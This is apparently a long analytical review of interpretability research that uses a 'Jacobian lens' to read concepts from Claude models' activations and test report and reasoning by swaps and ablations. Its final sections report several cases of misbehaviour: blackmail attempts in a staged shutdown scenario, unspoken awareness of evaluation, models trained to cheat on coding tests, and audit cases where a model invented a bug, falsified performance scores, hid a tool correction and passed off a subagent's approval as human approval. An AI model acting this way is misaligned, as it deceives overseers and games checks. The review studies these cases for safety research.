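The control rules out the explanation that the model outputs the word at the first opportunity, but a milder version remains possible. Suppose the injection adds 5 to the score of "lightning" at every position in the reply. In the middle of a fixed phrase, the expected next word might lead "lightning" by 12, so the model would still output the expected word. Where the reply is about to name a thought, almost any noun would fit, and the leading noun might be only 3 ahead, so the injection would put "lightning" first. The word would then appear only in the report, even though the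 model had done nothing special to consult its own state.

A better control would be a position where a noun is just as likely but which has nothing to do with introspection, such as the answer to a request to name any object. If "lightning" also ranked first there, the vector would be biasing the model towards the word in general. It would also help to compare the changes in score at each position, not only the ranks.

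The "elephant" answer also shows that the state can make only part of the report true. In both the lightning and elephant cases, the word the model named matched a concept in the lens, but the claim that someone had implanted the thought was true only for lightning. The model's answer depended on which concept was present, regardless of where it came from.

Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection, this version can't show whether the model would have noticed the injection unprompted. Measuring that requires trials with and without an injection, in which the model is free to say it detects nothing. If it claimed to detect a thought in 60% of each kind of trial, its claims of detection would not help distinguish trials with an injection from those without one, however often it named the right concept.

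### Splitting a concept's representation

Swaps and injections along lens vectors don't show whether other directions would work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts.

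They then used gradient pursuit to split each vector into a nonnegative combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. The researchers repeated the naming experiment with each part, after rescaling every change to the same size:

| Swap along | Trials with the new item in the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
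| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 0% |

The injected-thought experiment showed a similar pattern. Injecting the J-space part at its most effective strength produced correct reports nearly as often as injecting the lens vectors did. Injecting the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times that strength.

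The remainder could affect the output indirectly if a later layer detected the concept in it and wrote the concept back into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the relevant lens coordinates to their values in an undisturbed run, at every position and layer. The remainder then had no effect on naming and almost none on reports of injected thoughts. The researchers conclude that the J-space part makes a concept available for report.

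The small share of variance makes the result look more surprising than it is. Suppose the lens vector is (1, 0) and the concept vector is (1, 4). The J-space part is then (1, 0), which accounts for 1/17 of the squared length, or about 6%. The remainder is (0, 4), and its dot product with the lens vector is 0, so adding it doesn't change the word's lens score. When the J-space part is rescaled to the same length, 4, it becomes (4, 0) and raises the score by 4.

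The same thing happens with 16 vectors. With the best-fitting coefficients, the remainder is orthogonal to every vector whose coefficient is positive, and gradient pursuit comes close to this. So if the vector for the concept's own word is among the 16, the remainder has almost no average first-order effect on that word's score. The procedure removes the part known to promote the word and then tests whether the rest promotes it.

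Matching the sizes also favours the J-space part. It has 6.5% of the squared length, so it is normally a little over a quarter as long as the remainder, and rescaling strengthens it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% were measured with the two parts at equal lengths, so they don't show how much each contributes in an ordinary run. The injection experiment partly addresses this concern, because the remainder still had little effect when it was several times stronger.

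The clamp has a similar weakness. Near the output, a word's lens vector is almost the same as its row of the unembedding matrix, so holding the coordinate fixed there nearly fixes the word's score. This would stop the model from saying the word however it was computed, even if the computation bypassed the J-space until the last few layers. Clamping only the early and middle workspace layers would better test whether the computation passes through the J-space before then.

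Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a broader version of this objection in the invited responses. They argue that lens vectors might be unusually influential because the method selects directions that can have large effects, even if each vector works in its own way. They still think the evidence as a whole strongly supports the existence of some representations available for both report and reasoning.

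The remainder holds over 90% of the variance of a vector that the model produced when it was about to discuss the concept, yet later layers turned it into the right word in only about one trial in twenty. The construction didn't guarantee this result, because a large change can have an effect in a particular prompt even when small steps have zero effect on average. To show that the J-space is privileged, however, researchers would need a fairer comparison, such as with the directions outside it that most affect reports in the same prompts.

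Research that doesn't depend on the lens also suggests that the format of information affects whether a model can report it. Gurnee and colleagues describe work by Bogdan and Lindsey on how models store the names or traits of people and things. A model can store the same fact in one format for the entity under discussion and in another for an entity mentioned earlier. When asked directly, it can access only the format for the current entity. This supports the general idea that models can report some representations but not others, though it doesn't support the particular boundary drawn using the lens.

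### Holding a concept in mind

If the J-space holds what a model can report, instructions about what to think might change its contents. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at "ook", the middle token of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word over a range of layers, and "lemon" also appeared sometimes. Other layers showed words for the mental activity itself, such as "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". In the last layers, the lens showed "edly", the token the model was about to write.

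When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the list at the same token moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". In another version, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, "forty" appeared, along with wrong numbers such as 39, 41 and "fifty".

The link between lens vectors and output words doesn't explain these results, because the model copied the sentence correctly and nothing in the sentence calls for "orange". The target almost never appeared without an instruction to focus on it. With that instruction, it reached the top of the list in a substantial share of trials, and the share tended to be higher in larger models.

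Telling the model to ignore the subject reduced the rate but didn't bring it back to zero. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the "white bear" effect, in which people who try not to think of something think of it more than people who received no instruction. They then compared four ways of mentioning the subject, each with five to eight phrasings:

| Wording | Result on the category and arithmetic tasks |
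|---|---|
| Focus on it | Target appears on most trials |
| Mention it without any instruction | Only slightly less often than with "focus" |
| Don't think about it | About as often as with a bare mention |
| It is irrelevant to the task | Well below a bare mention, in every model |

Most of the increase over the baseline therefore comes from the prompt mentioning the subject, and only a modest part comes from deliberate control. Every version of the prompt names the subject, so the best evidence for control is that the model can reduce the target's presence when the prompt calls the subject irrelevant. The counting task gave less consistent results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true line length ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording of the instruction.

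On the category and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and position. A concept that appeared once would score the same as one that stayed throughout the sentence, so the success rates don't measure how long a concept stays present. They also don't test the accuracy of a later report. If someone asked what the model had been thinking about, it could answer "citrus fruits" by rereading the instruction.

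An instruction can also change the list without changing how the model represents the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the lens by several standard deviations. They also used a probe trained to recognise text that really had the property, after removing the probe's J-space component. The instruction kept the probe's reading within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas examples that really had the property moved it by three to six.

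So a high rank for "python" can mean that the model is imagining Python, not that it has mistaken JavaScript for Python. A word can also rank low when the text does have the property it names. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens's list.

### Labels that appear when a question asks for them

A model can use a property of a text without having that property's name in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by placing one of two questions before the same passage. One asked the model to predict the next word, which requires using some property of the passage, and the other asked it to name that property. Because the passage was identical, any difference in the lens output at its tokens had to come from the question.

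In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model output "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten words anywhere in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, it correctly output "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions. The pattern was the same for the past tense. In four further examples, covering British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone, the property's name appeared at several positions when the model had to name the property, but at few or none when it was predicting the next word.

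The model's predictions fitted the property every time. For example, it continued a British passage with "colour". It must therefore have represented the property under both questions, but the property's label reached the J-space under only one of them.

This limits how well the lens can predict reports. The model reports "adjective" as soon as it is asked, but someone reading the lens during the next-word task would find no sign of the word and might infer that the model couldn't report it. The question helps to produce the state as well as reveal it, so a word may be absent from the lens only because the task hasn't yet required it.

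Part of the effect could be priming, as with the bare mentions of citrus fruits. A question about parts of speech might make "noun" and "verb" more common as well as "adjective". The researchers counted positions for the correct label, so it would be useful to check whether the wrong labels also became more common.

### True and false reports

The clearest evidence that a state can cause a report without making it true comes from swaps that produce wrong answers. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages that never named the language they were written in, then asked it to identify the language. Swapping the "Spanish" and "French" vectors across the tokens of the question made the model call a Spanish passage French. Over eight passages, the answer changed to the swapped-in language on essentially every trial. When the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish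 despite the same swap.

The model still had correct information about the language and used it to write, but its report followed the altered lens coordinates. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so the list alone would not have shown that only the report depended on it.

The same happened with line lengths. A model that continues a passage with fixed-width lines has to keep track of how long each line is. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the model answered "46". A swap that replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but left the line breaks where they were. The result held across eleven passages. (How such swaps affect reasoning that the model doesn't voice is a separate question.)

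Researchers produced these false reports by changing the state that the report drew on. In ordinary use, the lens coordinates and the information the model uses for writing may agree most of the time, but the link from state to report doesn't guarantee it. Reports can also fail without any intervention, as some of the Yes or No answers in *Causal Tongue-Tie* did.

Reports about how a model reached an answer seem especially unreliable. Dehaene and colleagues cite 2025 work by the Anthropic group in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. The group found that some features respond to sums with particular last digits, while others produce an approximate total. In a later arithmetic example from Gurnee and colleagues, swapping the lens vectors of the two numbers in the first addition had essentially no effect on the answer, which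 suggests that this step took place outside the J-space. If reports draw mainly on the J-space, a model could correctly report the result of such a step without access to the procedure.

Dehaene and colleagues point to a similar problem in people, choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option they received is not the one they chose. They add that the comparison with the J-space still needs better documentation. Gurnee and colleagues mention research on a more favourable case, in which a small set of attention heads controls both what an image-processing model attends to and what it reports attending to. There is good reason to expect that report to be accurate, because the same mechanism produces both the report and the state it describes.

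Reports of experience are harder to assess, because there is no agreed way to check them. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness while ablating the ten most active lens vectors at each position in layers 38–54. An AI grader judged how often the answers used the language of experience. The rate fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the answers became detached and mechanical but remained fluent. Other changes of the same size barely changed the rate.

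Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of the layers and positions examined, and "feeling" at 17%. The ablation flattened the model's descriptions of itself, but it also flattened descriptions of what another person was feeling, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news, and reduced experiential language in fiction. The affected vectors evidently help the model write about experience in general, so neither the lens readings nor the ablation's effect on the model's self-descriptions shows that those descriptions are true.

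## Do the located states carry unspoken reasoning?

Tests of unspoken reasoning are less circular than the test in which a model names a sport, because the changed word never appears in the output. In the sport test, researchers change a word's lens vector and then check whether the model says that word. Replacing the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" as the model processes the prompt about the animal that spins webs should, by construction, make the model more likely to say "ant", but that doesn't imply that its answer will change from 8 to 6. If the lens list only tracked the reasoning without affecting it, the answer would stay at 8.

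### Changing a step the model never writes

The experiment comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, the lens list for the prompt includes "spider". Suppose an activation there has a coefficient of 3 along the lens vector for "spider" and 0.2 along the vector for "ant". A coordinate swap exchanges these coefficients and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including any information that the question is about legs. When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

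They obtained similar results on three other kinds of prompt:

| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night" | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small", in Chinese | "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" | The Chinese word for "big" | The Chinese word for "long" |
| Choose A or B after a good result with A | Words for repeating for words for switching | A | B |

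In the couplet, the swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so the model was already using the planned rhyme to choose earlier words. In the Chinese example, changing English words changed an answer in another language.

The last prompt gave the model a history of choices ending in A and said that the latest result had made it either happy or sad. Both versions told the model to consider repeating or switching its choice, but the lens mainly showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. The swap also worked in reverse, changing the sad version's answer from B to A.

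The researchers ran a larger test on 50 factual prompts that required one unspoken step. They replaced each intermediate with a random alternative from the same category and counted a success if the answer implied by the alternative ranked first. This succeeded 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt was one trial, the gap is only eight prompts, which is weak evidence that larger models rely more on these states. The success rates are more informative than the gap, because a swap that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce the one answer that fits a random replacement.

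### Could the intermediate contain the answer?

A swap could succeed without a second step of reasoning. If the lens vector for "spider" overlapped with that for "8", and "ant" with "6", swapping the animals would also push the model directly towards "6". Nanda considers a related possibility for prompts about capitals. The model might combine a general French direction with a direction for capital cities to get "Paris", without first identifying France and then looking up its capital.

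Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by swapping either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers. They argue that if the intermediate swap worked only through a hidden copy of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. They conclude that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. Nanda finds this convincing, although in his rerun on Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

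The comparison is weak because a swap can only exchange existing coefficients. In an early layer, before the model has worked out the answer, the coefficients for "8" and "6" may both be near zero, so swapping them does nothing. The coefficient for "spider" may already be large. With the earlier coefficients of 3 and 0.2, swapping "spider" and "ant" adds 2.8 times the "ant" vector. If a tenth of that vector pointed towards "6", this would add 0.28 units of "6" at a depth where the answer swap adds none. An answer hidden in the "ant" vector could therefore also make this swap take effect earlier. A fairer comparison would add the same fixed amount of the answer's vector at each depth.

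The choice between A and B is harder to explain this way, since "repeat" and "switch" have no obvious connection to either letter. "Switch" should lead to B after a history ending in A, and to A after a history ending in B. Testing the same vectors on both kinds of history would rule out a fixed link between a strategy and a letter.

Longer chains provide further evidence. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studied models that take images as input. In one example, the researchers showed a model a picture of the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital. The model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". Replacing only the components related to the country changed the answer to "Athens, Attica", so both the capital and the region changed to match the new country. The researchers excluded words from the final answer when they selected the components to change.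 This makes it less likely that the replacement components already contained the answer, though overlap between vectors could still introduce part of it.

### Inside and outside the J-space

As in the naming experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space part of each concept's representation with the remainder, using vectors derived without the lens. To get the vector for China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Varying the questions should reduce the influence of any particular answer on the vector.

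They split each vector into a nonnegative combination of 25 lens vectors, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 two-step prompts:

| Swap along | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

The J-space part had the larger effect despite its small share of the variance. But the remainder mattered more here than in the naming experiment. Swapping the remainder put the new answer first in 28% of trials here, while in the naming experiment it put the new item in the top five in only 5%. The two experiments used different vectors and scaled them differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the boundary of the J-space is less sharp for reasoning than for naming.

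The clamp held the lens coordinates for the intermediate's name, and for the other words in its J-space part, at their values in an undisturbed run. Unlike in the naming experiment, the researchers did not measure the words they clamped, such as "China", so the result is better evidence about how the computation works. It suggests that later layers use the remainder mostly by first writing the new concept into the J-space.

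However, the clamp also kept the original intermediate at full strength while the remainder pointed to a different one. The 6% could therefore mean that the lens coordinates dominate when the two parts conflict. The remainder may still have a larger direct effect when they agree, as they would in an ordinary run.

### One swap for several questions

If later layers can use a lens vector as a general representation of a country, swapping it for another country's vector should change the answers to different questions about that country. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". Swapping the "France" vector for the "China" vector in the middle layers changed the answers to the Chinese capital, the Chinese language and Asia.

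These prompts were part of the 192 trials described earlier, in which 76 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The trials covered four questions for each category of word, with 12 pairs of original and replacement words for each question. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a similar success rate of 42% on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

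The prompt in this test contains "France", so the concept is not unspoken, and the test adds little evidence that the lens finds inferred steps. It does show that several different computations can use the same vector, which is stronger evidence for a common representation than a swap that works on only one question.

To find out why many swaps failed, the researchers measured how strongly the original concept was present before the intervention. They took the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's lens vector, averaged over the positions of the word and the answer. Swaps tended to fail when this similarity was low. It was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

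Part of this relationship follows from the arithmetic of a swap. Exchanging coefficients of 3 and 0 moves the activation by three times the difference between the two lens vectors, while exchanging 0.3 and 0 moves it a tenth as far. Doubling the second swap still leaves it at a fifth of the size of the first. A swap can therefore fail because the source concept is weakly represented, even if the model uses that concept. Making every swap the same size would help show whether weakly represented concepts matter less.

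Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number words' lens vectors. The second explanation can't apply to all numbers, because swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did change the model's reports of line length.

### Tasks that don't follow the swap

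A model can also use information without the corresponding lens coordinates affecting the result. When the "Spanish" and "French" vectors were exchanged in the previous section, the model misreported the language of a Spanish passage but continued it in Spanish. The same experiment included questions that required a further step:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name a famous author in the passage's language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
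| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model had found this sentence by comparing the languages in its J-space, swapping the surrounding language to French should have hidden it. Across eight passages, answers to questions such as the one about authors changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks.

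The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still use the passage's unchanged activations when continuing the passage or looking for a change of language. The result shows that these tasks don't depend on the language coordinates at the question. Making the same swap within the passage would test whether they depend on those coordinates at all.

In the experiment on line length, Gurnee and colleagues asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, so the model needed the count but never wrote it. The model answered "F". After they replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties at every position, it answered "S". Numbers appeared in the lens at more positions for this question than when the model had to report the count itself.

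When the task was only to continue the text, the same swap didn't move the line breaks across the eleven passages. Numbers were also almost entirely absent from the lens. That absence is the main evidence, and it suggests that the model tracked line length in a form the lens doesn't display as numbers. The swap result adds little, because swapping coefficients near zero does almost nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that follow the swap as flexible and those that don't as automatic. Deciding whether a passage changes language counts as automatic, although it sounds like a deliberate judgement. The researchers suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. But this would make the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space true by definition. Anyone testing the claim would need to classify tasks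 before seeing the effects of an intervention, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict which computations will use the J-space.

### Removing the most active concepts

To test a wider range of tasks, the researchers removed the components of Sonnet 4.5's activations along the ten most active lens vectors at each token position. They did this over three ranges of layers, which they called light, medium and heavy ablation. To avoid removing words the model was about to produce, they spared any word in the top ten of its output without ablation.

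Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on the two-step prompts, which the unmodified model almost always answered correctly. The same procedure changed next-token predictions much less at most positions in ordinary text. The predictions it did change often required the model to infer something about the context. In one example, the prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, the model still produced a plausible word, but it no longer reflected the specific context.

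The researchers then ran a battery of fourteen tasks:

| Effect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Score fell well below that of unmodified Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
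| Depended on whether the model wrote out its steps | School mathematics problems, with and without written working |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that, without these components, the model can still parse and classify text but loses much of its ability to infer an abstract description of the context and use that description to produce new text.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the ablation impairs the model's ability to come up with words rather than its reasoning. Performance held up on tasks where the model mostly chose from a set of options or copied words from the prompt, and dropped on tasks where it had to come up with its own words. Trivia questions and exam questions can require the same fact, but only the trivia questions require the model to produce it without a list of options. Sparing the words about to appear doesn't fully rule this out, because the ablation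 could still remove a word the model was going to use several tokens later.

The results on mathematics problems count against this simpler explanation. Performance was substantially more robust to ablation when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though writing them out takes many more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the battery that ablation interferes specifically with unspoken steps.

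The ablation was tested on a broad range of tasks, but the controls were less complete. In preliminary tests, the researchers compared it with removing random directions over the medium range of layers. However, removing the same number of directions can change an activation by different amounts. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average only 0.25% of an activation's squared length, while the ten most active lens vectors can contain much more. The experiments on descriptions of experience used controls of equal size, but for the fourteen tasks the main comparison was with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. That comparison shows how large the losses are, but it doesn't show whether other changes of the same size would cause them.

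Wang and Reid used a more specific control on Qwen. On questions the model had answered correctly, they removed the ten lens vectors that best reconstructed each activation. The model still answered 64% correctly, compared with 97% when they removed the vectors for ten random words. Removing only the vector for the concept in the prompt left 72% of answers correct, while removing the vector for one unrelated word left them all correct. The particular words evidently matter, though these controls don't guarantee changes of equal size either.

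### Does any multi-step computation need such states?

Nanda regards the evidence for intermediates as strong but argues that we should expect to find them anyway. The residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, so a model that solves a problem in several steps must store its intermediate results there. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 in that order, for example, it needs to represent 7 between the addition and the multiplication. If models generally represent concepts as directions, there should be a direction for that 7. Researchers could then find an intermediate, or change an answer by altering it, even if the model had no special workspace.

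This argument explains some of the results well. In the earlier arithmetic example, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the order the model needed them. That is good evidence that the lens can find intermediate results, but any model that calculates in this order would have to represent 21 before 42.

The argument doesn't imply that gradients averaged over unrelated texts will find those results. The model could store 21 along a direction that has nothing to do with saying "21". So the need for intermediates doesn't establish that directions associated with words often overlap with the directions the model uses in its reasoning. The successful swaps along lens vectors and the large effect of the J-space part of the probes support that narrower claim.

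The reuse test also goes further, because a model could store a country in one form for questions about capitals and in another for questions about languages. Nanda expects a shared form here too, because if many parts of a network produce and use the same concept, a common direction saves them from handling several formats. He adds that a concept used by only one specialised pair of components might not have such a direction. The line-length result fits this, since the count that controls line breaks may have few other uses.

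The language experiment's results are harder to explain by the need for intermediates alone. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but changing it affected only some of them. A state can therefore be present in a form the model can use without contributing to the task at hand, so finding an intermediate in a lens list isn't enough to show that the model is reasoning with it.

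### What failed swaps leave open

On Sonnet 4.5, 30% of the two-step swaps failed, as did 60% of the swaps in the reuse test at normal strength. A failure could mean that the model doesn't use the intermediate, but it could also have several other causes.

Some swaps may fail because the model doesn't know the answer. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 63% of Wang and Reid's two-step prompts correctly without any intervention, and the swaps succeeded 52% of the time. If a model doesn't know how many legs an ant has, replacing "spider" with "ant" can't reliably produce "6".

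A swap may also leave other copies of the concept in place. On a riddle about Italy's former currency, the decomposition of Qwen's activations selected the English word "Italy" at 344 combinations of layer and position, and the Chinese word for Italy at 102. Exchanging only the English word would leave the Chinese one unchanged. A swap also changes the activation less when the original and replacement words have similar vectors. In Ouro-2.6B, another model that Wang and Reid tested, the vectors for two months had a cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.36 for two countries. With equal coefficients and vectors of length 1, a swap between months therefore moves the activation 28% less than a swap between countries. But similarity doesn't explain all the differences between categories, because animals had a similarity of only 0.39 and still swapped less reliably than countries.

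Timing can cause failures in two ways, which Wang and Reid separated using Ouro. This model passes a text through the same 48 layers four times. Swapping the concept during the second, third and fourth passes succeeded in 38% of trials in the reuse test. Swapping it in only one pass succeeded less often:

| Passes with a swap | Success rate | What happened in failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Second only | 21% | The new answer reached a median rank of 7, then fell to 44 by the end as the original recovered |
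| Third only | 29% | A mixture of both problems, according to Wang and Reid |
| Fourth only | 25% | The original answer was already first, and the new one rose only to a median rank of 11 |

After the early swap, later passes recomputed the original concept from the prompt. The late swap came after the answer was already fixed. Similar problems could arise in ordinary transformers, even though they don't repeat their layers. Later layers might restore the original concept from the text, or the model might retrieve the answer before the swap begins. Recording the rank of both answers after every layer, as Wang and Reid did after every pass, could show which problem caused a particular failure.

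Redundancy affects ablation in the same way. Removing one concept's vector during Ouro's second pass left every previously correct answer unchanged. When Wang and Reid instead removed the ten vectors that best reconstructed each activation during that pass, only 14% of those answers remained correct. A narrow ablation may therefore have no effect only because the model can restore what the researchers removed.

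Correct answers were also harder to change on average than incorrect ones across all three models and five datasets that Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. They measured the smallest change along a lens vector that altered a model's answer. They steered the last ten layers at the end of the prompt, using the vector for the word that most often ranked first in the lens list in those layers. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the required change averaged 13% of the activation's length for correct answers and 4% for incorrect ones.

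A swap of normal strength may therefore be too weak to overturn a stable answer. This doesn't easily explain why countries did best in the reuse test, since the model presumably recalls the capital of France as reliably as most of the other facts. Komanduri and colleagues also intervened close to the output, where the top word may be the answer itself, so their measure may reflect how stable the answer is more than how stable an unspoken step is.

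Finally, changing individual concepts may not be enough when reasoning depends on how they relate, such as which animal chased which. *A Bag of Concepts?* found that interventions in the J-space did not change which entity the model assigned to which role, although positive controls confirmed that the tests could detect such changes. Steering along the same directions had a narrow effect on what the model said about the roles in two of three models. The two-step prompts avoid this problem because the model can solve each one by identifying a single concept and looking up a fact about it.

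## States that a model does not voice

On the two-step prompts, the model had no reason to write down its intermediate. The difference between the lens list and the text matters more when the text omits something a reader would want to know, such as that the model has recognised a safety test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at identifying evaluations when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%). But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated less often (2.3% against 11.0%), so someone reading only the text would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

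### A staged blackmail scenario

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) applies the lens to a test of whether a model will resort to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens's lists included "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, they included "threat" and "survival". The lists had already included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

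To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers ablated the lens vectors of 28 related tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the prompt:

| | Unmodified | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

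In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model behaves well only partly because it recognises the test.

Anthropic describes the model as having privately noticed that the scenario was staged. That is true while the model reads the emails, but in 71% of the unmodified runs it later wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was staged. The lens detected this earlier, but someone reading the reasoning would usually have learned it anyway.

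The comparison is also only with unmodified runs, so it doesn't show whether removing 28 unrelated words would have led to some blackmail too. And the model may use the ablated concepts for more than spotting tests. The Opus 4.6 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, raises this possibility about a similar experiment, in which inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness made that model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. This could mean that the model would behave worse in real use than in tests. Or representing a request as a possible test could be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real requests. The 7% blackmail rate was therefore measured in a model that has difficulty representing anything as fake, and an unmodified model in a convincing situation might behave differently.

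### Suggestive words in audits

The lens's list differed more clearly from the model's text in an audit of Opus 4.5. An auditing agent gave the model invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply and reported made-up progress in interpretability. As the model read the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection.

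They also describe four cases from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What the model did | Words in the lens |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug, then added one and presented it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course; "fake" at the verb "add" |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "realistic" as it decided to do so; "manipulation" as it typed the values |
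| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so | "hiding" before the tool had replied; "secret" afterwards |
| Had a subordinate agent approve an action and treated this as human approval | "fake" and "fraud" in the message; "unsafe" as it acted |

The transcripts already show what the model did. The lens could add how the model interpreted its own actions, but most of these words are ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intent to make the false scores plausible, though it might also refer to the scores the system could realistically reach. "Hiding" can't refer to the replaced result, because it appeared before the wrong result existed. The researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. The lens also lists words separately, so its output doesn't show who is deceiving whom. "Fake" described other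 people's text in the audit of Opus 4.5 and the model's own work in the case of the invented bug.

A long transcript also gives an analyst many chances to find a suspicious word. With 2,000 tokens, 14 layers and ten words per list, there are 280,000 entries. An analyst who already knows that the model cheated tends to notice "manipulation" and pass over words that don't fit.

Anthropic made a similar inference in June 2026, a month before the lens paper. It said interpretability analyses indicated that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. To support such a claim, one would want to know how often the same internal signs appear during permitted actions.

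### Two models trained to misbehave

Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known fault. They allow a fairer test because researchers can compare the faulty model with a baseline on the same prompts.

The first came from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who taught a model to cheat on coding tasks by fine-tuning it on invented documents about such cheats and then training it on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. They then gave it safety training, which only partly removed the misbehaviour. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each stage with a baseline trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten on each of 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which included a test for the code to pass.

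When the researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word, these words were common after all three stages and almost absent in the baseline. One prompt was a request for a function to check credit card numbers, which gave no reason to expect deception. The baseline's list for this prompt included "code" and "request", while the other lists included "secretly" and "fraud".

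The words already appeared after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. Later training made them more common, and safety training made them less common. They may therefore reflect what the model had read about cheating as well as any intention to cheat, and an analyst who saw only the list couldn't separate the two.

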